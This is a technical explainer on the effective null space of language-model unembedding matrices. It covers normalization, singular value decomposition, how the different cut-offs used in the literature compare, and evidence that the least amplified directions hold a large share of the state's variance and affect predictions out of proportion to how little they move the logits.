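# The effective null space of the unembedding matrix as a computational channel

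## From the residual stream to a probability

The unembedding matrix is the last learned matrix in a language model. It takes the model's final internal state, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and produces one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Changing the state along some directions moves these scores a great deal, and along others hardly at all. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it sends exactly to zero. The *effective* null space of the unembedding is a looser notion, the span of the directions that the matrix amplifies least. A model can write a large vector there and leave the scores almost unchanged. Models do this in practice, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces one use of it to a small group of neurons that adjust how confident a prediction is, with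 little effect on which token ranks highest.

The few steps from the final state to a probability are easy to follow by hand in a toy case. Suppose a model has just processed the words "The kettle is on the". Its vocabulary has three tokens, "stove", "table" and "moon", and its internal state has three coordinates.

### The final state and its normalization

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a bank of simple units (neurons) that works on each position separately. For every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the vector that the model stores for the token at that position, and each layer reads it and adds the result of its computation.

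*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds to it stays until another layer cancels it. After the last layer, the state $r$ at the last position is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the heads and neurons have written there. The norm of the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, and the model applies a final normalization before the unembedding.

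Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common versions as a way to speed up training. For a state with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(r)=\gamma\odot\frac{r-\bar r\,\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\epsilon}}+\beta .$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the coordinates, $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of all ones, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns the weights $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$, which each have one entry per coordinate, and $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication. The formula subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by the learned weights, and adds the bias.

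Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the division does the useful work and that models could do without the subtraction. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r)=\gamma\odot\frac{r}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j r_j^2+\epsilon}} .$$

RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes, has no learned bias. When the coordinates of the state already average zero, dividing by their root mean square, as RMSNorm does, is the same as dividing by their standard deviation, as LayerNorm does. Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm with 7% to 64% less running time. The Llama and Qwen families now use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 and Pythia (a set of open research models) use LayerNorm.

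Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *Re-Introducing LayerNorm* that when LayerNorm subtracts the mean, it deletes the component of the vector along $\mathbf 1$. LayerNorm then rescales what remains to length $\sqrt d$. RMSNorm rescales the whole vector to that length without deleting anything. Gupta and colleagues also found that models trained with RMSNorm end up with states nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, so in practice the deletion changes little.

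Suppose the toy model's final state is $(2,-2,2)$, with all learned weights equal to one and no bias. Its root mean square is 2, so RMSNorm returns $(1,-1,1)$, which has length $\sqrt 3$. LayerNorm would return about $(0.71,-1.41,0.71)$, which has the same length but coordinates that sum to zero. A state ten times as long, $(20,-20,20)$, gives the same two results, so normalization removes the state's overall length. It preserves the proportions, and because the output length is fixed, a large component in one direction leaves less length for all the others.

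### Logits and the softmax

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token, and the score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized state. Give the toy model, which uses RMSNorm, these rows:

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 3 | 0.1 | 5 |
| table | 0 | −0.2 | 5 |
| moon | −3 | 0.1 | 5 |

With the normalized state $(1,-1,1)$ the logits come to 7.9 for "stove", 5.2 for "table" and 1.9 for "moon". The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $\ell_t$ and dividing by the total:

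$$p_t=\frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\ell_{t'}}} .$$

The result is 93.5% for "stove", 6.3% for "table" and 0.2% for "moon".

Adding the same number $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor $e^c$, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and the log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the difference of their logits. The third coordinate of the toy model contributes 5 to every logit here, so the probabilities would be the same without it. By contrast, multiplying all the logits by a common factor stretches or shrinks their differences, which makes the prediction more or less confident.

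### Singular directions and singular values

The toy matrix makes it easy to see which coordinates matter, since each coordinate acts on the logits in its own separate pattern. Real unembedding matrices mix their coordinates. Singular value decomposition finds a new set of perpendicular axes for the state along which the mixing disappears. It splits a matrix $W$ with $d$ columns, one for each coordinate of the state, into $d$ simple pieces:

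$$W=\sigma_1 a_1 v_1^\top+\sigma_2 a_2 v_2^\top+\cdots+\sigma_d a_d v_d^\top .$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are never negative and, by convention, run from largest to smallest. The singular directions $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of states, and the $a_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors over the vocabulary. Moving the state one unit along $v_i$ moves the vector of logits a distance of $\sigma_i$ along $a_i$. Because the $a_i$ are perpendicular, the squared distance the logits move under any change of state is the sum of the squared distances along each $a_i$.

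In the toy matrix, the singular directions are the three coordinates. A unit step along the first moves the logits of "stove", "table" and "moon" by $(3,0,-3)$, a distance of 4.24. A unit step along the second moves them by $(0.1,-0.2,0.1)$, a distance of 0.24, and one along the third moves them by $(5,5,5)$, a distance of 8.66.

An unembedding matrix with a singular value of zero has an exact null space, but the shape of these matrices doesn't force one to exist. GPT-2 Small maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits, so every direction in the residual stream can have a distinct effect on the logits.

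### Folding and centring

Decomposing the raw matrix $W_U$ can mislead. In the toy case, its largest singular value belongs to the third coordinate, which has no effect on any probability. Before decomposing the matrix, researchers therefore fold in the normalization's learned weights and remove whatever cannot change the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues observe that everything in LayerNorm except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The learned weights $\gamma$ multiply the coordinates just before the unembedding does, so the two steps combine into one matrix, $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$. If the toy model had learned a weight of 0.1 for the second coordinate, the true amplification of that direction would be 0.024, and the raw matrix would overstate it tenfold. The bias $\beta$ adds the same offset to the logits in every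 context. The divisor depends on the state, so it has to stay outside, as a single number that rescales all the coordinates at that position.

Centring removes the shift that all logits share by subtracting from each column of the folded matrix that column's average over the vocabulary. In the toy matrix, the third column becomes zero and the other two, which already average zero, are unchanged. The singular values are now 4.24, 0.24 and 0, and the direction that seemed to matter most now correctly ranks last. Analyses of the difference between two tokens' logits can skip this step because the shared shift cancels, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes.

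LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the all-ones component of the state before the unembedding acts. This component does not affect the divisor either, because the standard deviation ignores a shift common to all coordinates. A write along the all-ones direction therefore has no effect on the prediction in any context, whereas a write along a direction with a small singular value still lengthens the vector that the model normalizes. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so in RMSNorm models the all-ones direction counts towards the divisor like any other.

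Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, puts these steps into one formula,

$$W=C_V\,W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,R ,$$

where $C_V$ does the centring over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $R$ restricts the state to vectors whose coordinates average zero. For RMSNorm models $R$ is simply the identity. The matrices that Xu decomposes have these sizes:

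| Model | Final normalization | Rows (vocabulary) | Directions of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | LayerNorm | 50,304 | 2,047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | 128,256 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RMSNorm | 151,936 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMSNorm | 151,936 | 4,096 |

Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, and the mean subtraction removes one dimension. The rows of the unembedding matrix include reserved and padding entries, to which the models assign almost no probability. The square of a singular value is the sum, over all rows, of each row's squared component along the singular direction. The singular value therefore measures how widely the whole vocabulary spreads along that direction, and a padding token counts as much as the most likely next word.

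### Reading internal vectors through the unembedding

Every layer adds to the same vector that the unembedding finally multiplies, so we can also apply the unembedding before the last layer. The logit lens takes the residual stream after a middle layer, applies the final normalization and the unembedding as if no layers followed, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. On GPT-2, the middle layers often yield plausible guesses that later layers refine, but on some other models the early layers yield nonsense.

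Direct logit attribution asks a narrower question, namely how much one component contributed to one token's final logit. The final state is a sum of component outputs $c_i$, and if one fixes the divisor at the value $s(r)$ that it had in the actual run, the whole path to the logits becomes linear and each component gets a share of its own. For an RMSNorm model, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) writes the share of a component in the logit of token $t$ as

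$$\frac{\gamma\odot c_i}{s(r)}\cdot W_U[t] ,$$

where $W_U[t]$ is the token's row. For LayerNorm, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) fixes the standard deviation in the same way, and again the shares add up to approximately the logit. The bookkeeping can be very close. In one example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the shares for the margin between two tokens sum to within 0.04 logits of the exact value, 4.31. The same example is a warning about net figures, since the final layer's share of +0.7 logits hides a group of features worth +3.5 that others mostly cancel.

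Both techniques inherit the amplification factors of the unembedding. Suppose one neuron in the toy model wrote $(0,-2,0)$ into the final state and everything else wrote $(2,0,2)$. The neuron supplied a third of the state's squared length. Its share of the 2.7-logit lead of "stove" over "table" is −0.3, against +3.0 for the rest, so an analyst ranking components by their shares would overlook it. But the neuron's output also entered the divisor, which the method holds fixed. The shares are therefore correct for the current state, but they do not predict what would happen if the neuron's output were removed. Stolfo and colleagues make this point about the neurons they studied, and direct logit attribution would have missed those neurons' effect on confidence.

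Direct logit attribution and the logit lens also miss what later layers do with a vector. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al.) describes attention heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote, and shows that direct logit attribution gives misleading results because it does not account for the erasure. In the middle of the network, a vector that a later attention head will use may lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding hardly amplifies, so the logit lens's list of top tokens would not show it.

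There may be plenty of room for such vectors. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with high-dimensional state vectors, the token embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which left most of them free for layers to store information for one another. Whatever a layer writes in those free dimensions stays in the stream, adds to its norm, and is available to every later layer.

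## What the effective null space is and how large it is

The size of the effective null space depends on how small a singular value of the unembedding must be to count as zero. The strictest choice counts only singular values that equal zero, which gives the exact null space of the folded and centred matrix $W$. The corresponding singular directions span this space, and their number is its dimension. A layer could write a vector of any length there without changing any logit difference, as long as the normalization's divisor stayed the same.

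Trained matrices seldom have an exact null space. After folding and centring, a direction is exactly null only if every token's row has the same component along it, so that all the logits shift together. The toy matrix has such a direction because its third column is constant. In GPT-2 Small, all 50,257 learned components would have to be equal. The dependable exception is the all-ones direction in models that use LayerNorm, which removes it, whereas RMSNorm does not. This difference is visible in the logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) finds that the last singular value of the collected logits drops sharply for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not for Llama, which uses RMSNorm.

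*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a method for flagging false answers from a model's internal states. It splits the state into a "semantic" part, along directions with positive singular values, and a "reasoning" part, along directions with singular value zero. Singular values of exactly zero rarely occur in practice, so the method uses the directions with the smallest singular values for the reasoning part.

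That substitution turns the null space into the *effective* null space. One sorts the singular values from largest to smallest, picks a number $k$, and takes the span of the last $k$ directions:

$$N_k=\mathrm{span}(v_{d-k+1},\dots,v_d) .$$

Every vector $x$ in $N_k$ satisfies

$$\|Wx\|\le\sigma_{d-k+1}\,\|x\| ,$$

so the largest singular value inside the subspace limits how far a write of a given length can move the logits. With a small $k$ this limit is tight, and it loosens as $k$ grows. Nothing in the algebra picks $k$, so any statement about the size of the effective null space is partly a statement about somebody's cut-off.

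### Cut-offs in use

In GPT-2 Small the choice looks easy. Stolfo and colleagues computed the 768 singular values of its unembedding and saw a sharp drop to near zero around index 755. They took the bottom 12 directions, 1.6% of the total, as the effective null space. The *Stealing* paper found that GPT-2 Small's final states occupy only 757 independent directions out of a possible 768, which leaves almost the same number, 11, unused. This is partly separate evidence, because it describes the states and not the unembedding's weights.

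The count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The figure of 757 comes from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In 64-bit arithmetic all 768 directions are in use, but about a dozen singular values are much smaller than the rest. So even in the clearest case, the directions with the smallest singular values are null only to within some tolerance.

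For larger models, Stolfo and colleagues defined the effective null space as a fixed share of the singular directions instead of looking for a drop in the singular values. In Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, they took the 40 lowest of 4,096 directions, or about 1%. They also used 1% for GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Google's Gemma 2B.

A cut of 5% is more common. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, sorted the singular directions of the three LLaMA-2 models into twenty equal bands and called the bottom band "dark", by analogy with dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. In the 13B model, this band holds 256 of 5,120 directions. Xu uses the same twenty bands. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, use the bottom 205 of 4,096 directions to intervene on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But when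 they build a detector for answers that contradict a source text, they tune the size of the subspace on a small validation set.

Hu and colleagues also tuned the size of the subspace. Their default is the bottom 5%, but they tried 32 to 1,024 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 256 gave the best detection. They describe 256 as about 5% of the state, but it is 6.3% in the Llama model and 7.1% in the Qwen model. They warn that a larger subspace makes the detector more likely to overfit, so the best size depends on the detector and its training data as well as on the unembedding.

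*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) returns to the rule that had worked for GPT-2 Small, starting the effective null space at a sharp drop in the singular values. The sizes it reports for five models are hard to reconcile with that rule. For GPT-2 Small it reports 40 directions, more than three times the 12 that Stolfo and colleagues took from the same model. For the other four models, which come from four different developers, it reports either 96 of 4,096 directions or 48 of 2,048, both exactly 3/128 of the total. Four separately trained matrices are unlikely to drop at the same relative position, so a common fraction probably played some part in the choice.

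The table compares the sizes. The 5% column is calculated arithmetically for every model, and the last column gives the number of directions with near-zero singular values, where someone has counted them.

| Model | Coordinates of the state | Stolfo and colleagues | Tighidet and colleagues | Bottom 5% | Near-zero directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 12 | 40 | 38 | about 12 |
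| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | about 10 | – | 51 | none |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | about 20 | – | 102 | none |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | – | 48 | 102 | none |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | – | – | 205 | none |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | – | 48 | 102 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | – | 96 | 205 | – |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 | 40 | – | 205 | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 5,120 | – | – | 256 | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 8,192 | – | – | 410 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | – | 96 | 205 | – |
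| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | – | – | 205 | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | – | – | 179 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | – | – | 102 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | – | – | 205 | 2 |

The choice of cut-off affects any score based on the effective null space. A common score is the fraction of a vector's length that lies in that space. For a random vector, the expected share of the squared length is $k/d$, so the fraction of the length is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In GPT-2 Small this is 0.13 with 12 directions and 0.23 with 40. A neuron that scores 0.23 is therefore well above chance with 12 directions but at chance with 40. Scores from papers that use different cut-offs are comparable only after adjusting for the chance level.

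### Near-zero and weakly amplified directions

Xu measured the singular values of ten models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3 at 1.7 and 8 billion. In every model, the values decline smoothly across the 5% mark. The largest singular value inside the bottom band is within 0.3% of the one just outside it, so the edge of the band is a convention.

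The mean squared singular value inside the band is between 31% and 41% of the mean over the whole spectrum. A step in a random direction within the band therefore moves the logits 56 to 64% as far as a step of the same length in a random direction of the whole space. The singular values show only that the unembedding amplifies these directions weakly, not that they are nearly invisible, as several papers describe them.

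In the bottom band, Qwen3-8B has two singular values below a twentieth of the band's median, and Qwen3-1.7B has three. Xu traces these to the final normalization, where the learned weight $\gamma$ is close to zero on a few coordinates, so the model multiplies those coordinates by almost zero before applying the unembedding. The band's remaining 203 directions in Qwen3-8B, and 99 in Qwen3-1.7B, are only weakly amplified, like the bottom-band directions in Pythia and Llama.

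GPT-2 Small has about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits, the Qwen3 models have two or three, and the Pythia models and Llama-3.1-8B have none. If weakly amplified directions also count, the size of the effective null space depends on what share of directions one chooses to include. The two groups need separate treatment because a large write along a direction in the first group affects the prediction almost only through the final normalization's divisor, while the same write along a weakly amplified direction also moves the logits by a good fraction of the usual amount.

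Hu and colleagues say that the last 5% of singular values are markedly smaller than the others in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and that one can safely ignore the information they hold. Xu also measured Llama-3.1-8B and found no gap. Both findings can hold if the spectrum bends downwards near its end without a break. Cancedda describes a similar shape in LLaMA-2 13B, with one very large singular value followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. The two measurements of Llama-3.1-8B also use different matrices, since Hu and colleagues decompose the raw unembedding and Xu does not.

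The conflict is harder to resolve for Pythia-1.4B. Tighidet and colleagues fold and centre the matrix as Xu does, but they start the effective null space at a sharp drop 48 directions from the end, whereas Xu finds no near-zero singular values. The drop may be the singular value curve steepening at its end, and where the steepening starts is a matter of judgement.

Hu and colleagues also give a formal condition for a safe cut. The discarded part of the matrix should be much smaller than the part that remains, with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) as the measure of size:

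$$\sqrt{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}\;\ll\;\sqrt{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2} ,$$

where $k$ now counts the directions one keeps. In Xu's ten models the bottom band holds about 1.6 to 2.1% of the sum of squares, so the left side is 13 to 14% of the right. That sounds reassuring until one works out the figure for 5% of directions with perfectly average singular values, which is 23%. The condition mostly registers that 5% is a small share. It cannot single out one cut-off, and it does not separate near-zero directions from weak ones. Whether a small loss in this norm means a small loss in the prediction is a further question, and Xu's evidence is that it does not.

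### Raw, folded and centred matrices

The effective null space also depends on which matrix one decomposes. A variation on the toy model shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose the final normalization had learned the weights $\gamma=(0.05,1,1)$, so that it nearly switches off the first coordinate, much as the Qwen3 models do with a few of theirs. The three coordinates remain the singular directions at every stage, with these singular values:

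| Matrix | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Least amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4.24 | 0.24 | 8.66 | 2 |
| Folded | 0.21 | 0.24 | 8.66 | 1 |
| Folded and centred | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0 | 3 |

When the effective null space is limited to one direction, the three matrices give three spaces that do not overlap. The last row is the relevant one for predictions.

The unembedding matrices of real models have thousands of singular directions, and folding can reorder them more than centring can. Centring subtracts a rank-one matrix, and a standard result guarantees that no singular value falls below the next one in the uncentred list. Centring can therefore shift singular values by at most one place, but it can still rotate singular directions whose values are close together, as they are in smooth spectra. Folding multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, which can rearrange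 the whole list and create near-zero directions that the raw matrix does not have.

Published work uses all three versions. Stolfo and colleagues, Tighidet and colleagues, and Xu fold and centre. Cancedda folds but does not centre, so the large first singular value in the LLaMA-2 spectra may include some of the shift that all logits share. However, Cancedda also finds that a token's component along that top direction closely tracks the token's frequency. Hu and colleagues decompose the raw matrix, as do the formulas of Kuleshova and colleagues.

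The directions from a raw decomposition are valid for the state after the multiplication by $\gamma$. Projecting a residual stream state from an earlier layer onto them therefore uses axes meant for a different space. The effect is large in the Qwen3 models, where a few of the learned weights are close to zero, and would disappear if all the weights were equal.

Xu repeated the main measurements with the other two versions of the matrix. The results kept the same direction for all ten models in the folded but uncentred basis, and for nine in the raw basis. The exception was Pythia-70M. A change inside its raw band altered the prediction 0.71 times as much as a random change of the same length, whereas a change inside its folded and centred band altered the prediction more than a random change did.

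### Small amplification and small content

The singular values of the unembedding matrix are computed from its weights, so they don't determine how much of the state lies along each singular direction. That has to be measured from the activations.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "null space" for directions along which activations vary little. The paper computes the covariance of activations over 200 prompts at three depths of a Llama and a Qwen model, and counts a direction as null if its singular value is below 0.01. The singular values drop sharply after the first 50 to 140 dimensions. Since the activations have 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions, well over 90% of the space would count as null. The paper concludes that moving along these directions has no measurable effect on the logits.

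The covariance does not support that conclusion. In the toy model, if the first coordinate equalled 2 in every context, it would have no variance and would count as null, even though a unit step along it moves the logits by 4.24. The number of prompts may also limit the count. If each prompt contributed one vector, 200 prompts could show at most 199 directions of variation, however wide the model.

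The bottom band holds a lot of content even though its amplification is small. Xu took the residual stream after each of the two layers before the final state, applied the final normalization, and measured how the variance across documents divides among the twenty bands. Across the ten models, the bottom band held 7.5 to 33% of the variance, which is 1.5 to 6.6 times its 5% share of the directions.

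The top band, which the unembedding amplifies most, held 1.3 to 3.4 times its share of the variance. The excess faded within one or two bands of each end, and the bands in between held about their share or less. Variance in these late states is therefore concentrated at both ends of the spectrum, so ranking directions by variance would put the least amplified ones near the top of the list.

A few coordinates of a transformer's state often take extreme values, and these alone could produce such a pattern. Xu tested this in the Pythia models by removing the 16 coordinates with the largest mean square and, in a separate test, the 16 with the largest variance. The bottom band's excess remained in both tests.

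The results are nearly the same at the final state. Xu compared how far a document's state departs from the average in the bottom band and in random subspaces of equal size. In eight models, the squared departure was 2.8 to 5.6 times as large in the band, where it made up roughly 14 to 28% of the state's total squared distance from the average. In the two smallest models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the ratios were only 0.92 and 0.96.

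Other studies measure norm instead of variance. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls the last singular directions a quasi-null space and repeats an earlier finding that they account for a substantial portion of the residual stream's norm. The two measures can give different results because a component that is the same in every context adds to the norm but not to the variance.

Papers also use different ratios to measure how much of a state lies in the bottom band. Cancedda divides the norm of the state inside the band by the norm outside it, while Kuleshova and colleagues divide the norm inside by the norm of the whole state. A state with norm 3 inside the band and 4 outside has a total norm of 5, so it scores 0.75 on the first measure and 0.6 on the second, and 36% of its squared norm is in the band. A random vector would score about 0.23 and 0.22, with 5% of its squared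 norm in the band.

In LLaMA-2 13B, Cancedda found that the average of the first ratio over all tokens stays below 0.75 at every layer. The ratio varies widely between positions, though. At the first token, which attracts attention from heads with nothing useful to attend to, the state lies almost entirely inside the band through most of the layers.

Xu also measured the band that Hu and colleagues use, computed from the raw matrix, and found that it holds 24% of the squared length of the normalized final state in Llama-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. These shares include the constant component, while the 14 to 28% from the folded and centred band leave it out, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

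In the Qwen3 models, much of the content sits in the near-zero directions. When Xu replaced each state's component in the folded and centred bottom band with its average, the two near-zero directions of Qwen3-8B accounted for 43% of the squared length of the change, and the other 203 directions accounted for the rest. In Qwen3-1.7B, the three near-zero directions accounted for 38%. The final normalization's learned weights shrink anything the model writes along these directions to almost nothing, but they act only after the division, so the write still counts in full towards the divisor.

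## Whether small changes in the logits mean small changes in the prediction

A smaller change in the logits can produce a larger change in the prediction. In ten open models, Xu found that changes to the final state inside the bottom band of the spectrum moved the logits less than random changes of the same length but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. This contradicts the assumption researchers usually make when they describe the least amplified directions by how little they move the logits, which is that small changes in the logits mean small changes in the prediction.

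### Logit distance and prediction change

Suppose a change to the normalized state moves the logits by $\delta\ell$, a vector with one entry per token, centred so that its entries average zero. Xu's *logit distance* is the squared length of this vector,

$$D=\|\delta\ell\|^2 .$$

The *prediction change* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the prediction $p$ before the change with the prediction $p'$ after it:

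$$K=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{p'_t} .$$

For small changes, $K$ is close to half the variance of the logit changes, where each token counts in proportion to its probability. Xu calls this approximation the Fisher term, $F=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta\ell)$. Both $D$ and $F$ are sums over all pairs of tokens:

$$D=\frac1V\sum_{s<t}(\delta\ell_s-\delta\ell_t)^2,\qquad F=\frac12\sum_{s<t}p_s\,p_t\,(\delta\ell_s-\delta\ell_t)^2 .$$

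Both formulas contain the same squared bracket, which is the squared change in the log-odds of two tokens (the log of the ratio of their probabilities). In $D$ every pair has weight $1/V$, while in $F$ a pair's weight is half the product of the two tokens' probabilities. The 50,304 tokens of a Pythia model form about 1.27 billion pairs, and in any one context nearly all of these include a token with almost no chance of coming next. These pairs make up most of the logit distance but contribute very little to the Fisher term.

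Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the". Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" a 50% probability each. If the logit of "cup" rises by $\epsilon$ and that of "glass" falls by the same amount, the logit distance is $2\epsilon^2$ and the Fisher term is $\epsilon^2/2$. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the logit distance is 0.5, the probabilities move to 73% and 27%, and the exact prediction change is 0.12. Making the same changes to the logits of "trombone" and "senate" gives the same logit distance but doesn't change the prediction. Moving the logits of 50,000 implausible words by 0.1 each, half up and half down, gives a logit distance of 500, a thousand times as large, and still doesn't change the prediction.

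The logit distance limits how much the prediction can change. The variance of a set of numbers is at most a quarter of its squared range, and the squared range of $\delta\ell$ is at most $2D$, so $F\le D/4$. The same bound on the variance applies at every point on the way from $p$ to $p'$, which gives $K\le D/4$ for changes of any size. The "cup" and "glass" case has $F=D/4$ exactly. If all $V$ tokens were equally probable, $F$ would be $D/(2V)$, which in a Pythia model is about 25,000 times smaller than $D/4$. A small enough logit distance therefore guarantees a small prediction change. At larger distances, a change that moves the logits less than another may still alter the prediction more.

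### Why the singular value cancels

A step of length $\epsilon$ along a single singular direction $v_i$ moves the logits by $\epsilon\sigma_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the unit vector that gives the pattern of the movement over the vocabulary. The logit distance is then $\epsilon^2\sigma_i^2$ and the Fisher term is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\sigma_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)$. Dividing one by the other removes both the length of the step and the singular value:

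$$\frac FD=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)\qquad(\sigma_i>0).$$

The remaining effect depends only on how much the probable tokens differ in the pattern $a_i$. A singular value is small when the vocabulary as a whole varies little along its direction, but the few probable tokens may still vary a lot along it.

The toy model shows the same thing in numbers. Its prediction was 93.5% "stove", 6.3% "table" and 0.2% "moon". For a short step along each of the first two coordinates, the measures per unit of squared step length are:

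| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 4.24 | 0.24 |
| Logit distance $D$ | 18 | 0.06 |
| Fisher term $F$ | 0.30 | 0.0026 |
| $F/D$ | 0.017 | 0.044 |

Coordinate 1 mainly separates "stove" from "moon", and "moon" hardly matters in this context. Coordinate 2 separates "table" from the other two, so a given logit distance along it changes the prediction 2.6 times as much. But a hidden-state step of equal length has about 1/115 the effect on the prediction along coordinate 2, because its singular value is much smaller. A high ratio of prediction change to logit change is therefore not enough to make a direction important. Whether it makes up for the weak amplification depends on the actual matrix and predictions.

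### Replacing the content of the bottom band

Xu ran each of the ten models on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and examined the final state at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. Xu used 512 of the documents only to compute the average state. In each of the other 1,024, Xu replaced the state's component in the bottom band with its average value, which removed whatever distinguished that document from the others within the band and left the rest of the state unchanged.

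For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with as many directions as the band, then rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change in that document. Without rescaling, a larger effect could come from a larger change, because states depart from the average much further inside the band than in a typical subspace. Xu also held the final normalization's divisor at its original value, so the replacement could affect the prediction only by moving the logits directly, not by changing their scale through the divisor.

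In every model, when Xu replaced the band's content, the squared distance that the logits moved was only 0.09 to 0.29 times as large as under random changes. But the prediction changed several times more than under random changes, and the model's loss (the negative log probability of the word that actually came next) also rose several times more. The top token changed in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% under random changes. The share of documents in which the top token was correct fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 points under random changes.

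To find where on the spectrum this happens, Xu computed the Fisher term per unit of logit distance in each of the twenty bands and divided it by the same ratio for random subspaces. The result, which Xu calls the consequence spectrum, stays within about a factor of two of random over most of the bands, then rises steeply in the last few and peaks in the bottom band in all ten models. In one of Xu's runs, the bottom band's value was between 12 and 38.

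The effects behind these averages vary widely between documents. Per unit of logit distance, the band's change affected the prediction more than the random changes did in 83 to 93% of documents. Its total effect was larger in only 47 to 68%, because it moved the logits much less. In the median document, the extra loss compared with random changes was between −0.13 and 0.02 nats, which is practically nothing. (An extra nat of loss means that the probability of the observed word fell by a factor of 2.7.) The tenth of documents with the largest extra loss accounted for 63 to 115% of the total. This share can exceed 100% because the combined extra loss of the other documents can be slightly negative. So for a typical next word, replacing the band's content raises the loss no more than a random change of the same length, and the large average comes from a minority of words for which it raises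 the loss a great deal.

The bottom band's effect on the loss is large for the distance it moves the logits, but in most of the models it is no larger than the top band's, so "disproportionately" in Xu's title should also not be taken to mean "most". In nine of the ten models, replacing the content of the top band raised the loss at least as much as replacing that of the bottom band, by 0.96 to 1.75 nats against 0.17 to 1.23. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, with 0.60 nats for the top band and 0.79 for the bottom. The top band has its effect by moving the logits a long way.

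Cancedda had already seen part of this in the LLaMA-2 models, where removing the bottom band after the final layers raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Xu also matched lengths and separated the change in the logits from the change in the prediction.

Several checks make it unlikely that the result is an artefact of the set-up:

- When Xu let the model recompute the divisor after the change, the prediction change and the extra loss stayed above random in every model.
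- A subspace of the same size along which the states vary most had a ratio of only 0.4 to 2.5 per unit of logit distance, so large variance does not explain the effect.
- Xu repeated the comparison at earlier positions in the text, on program code and in two instruction-tuned models. Per unit of logit distance the band stayed above random in all 56 combinations of model, text and position.

The comparison at equal length failed in one of the 56, Qwen3-8B after only eight tokens of code.

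### The leading candidates

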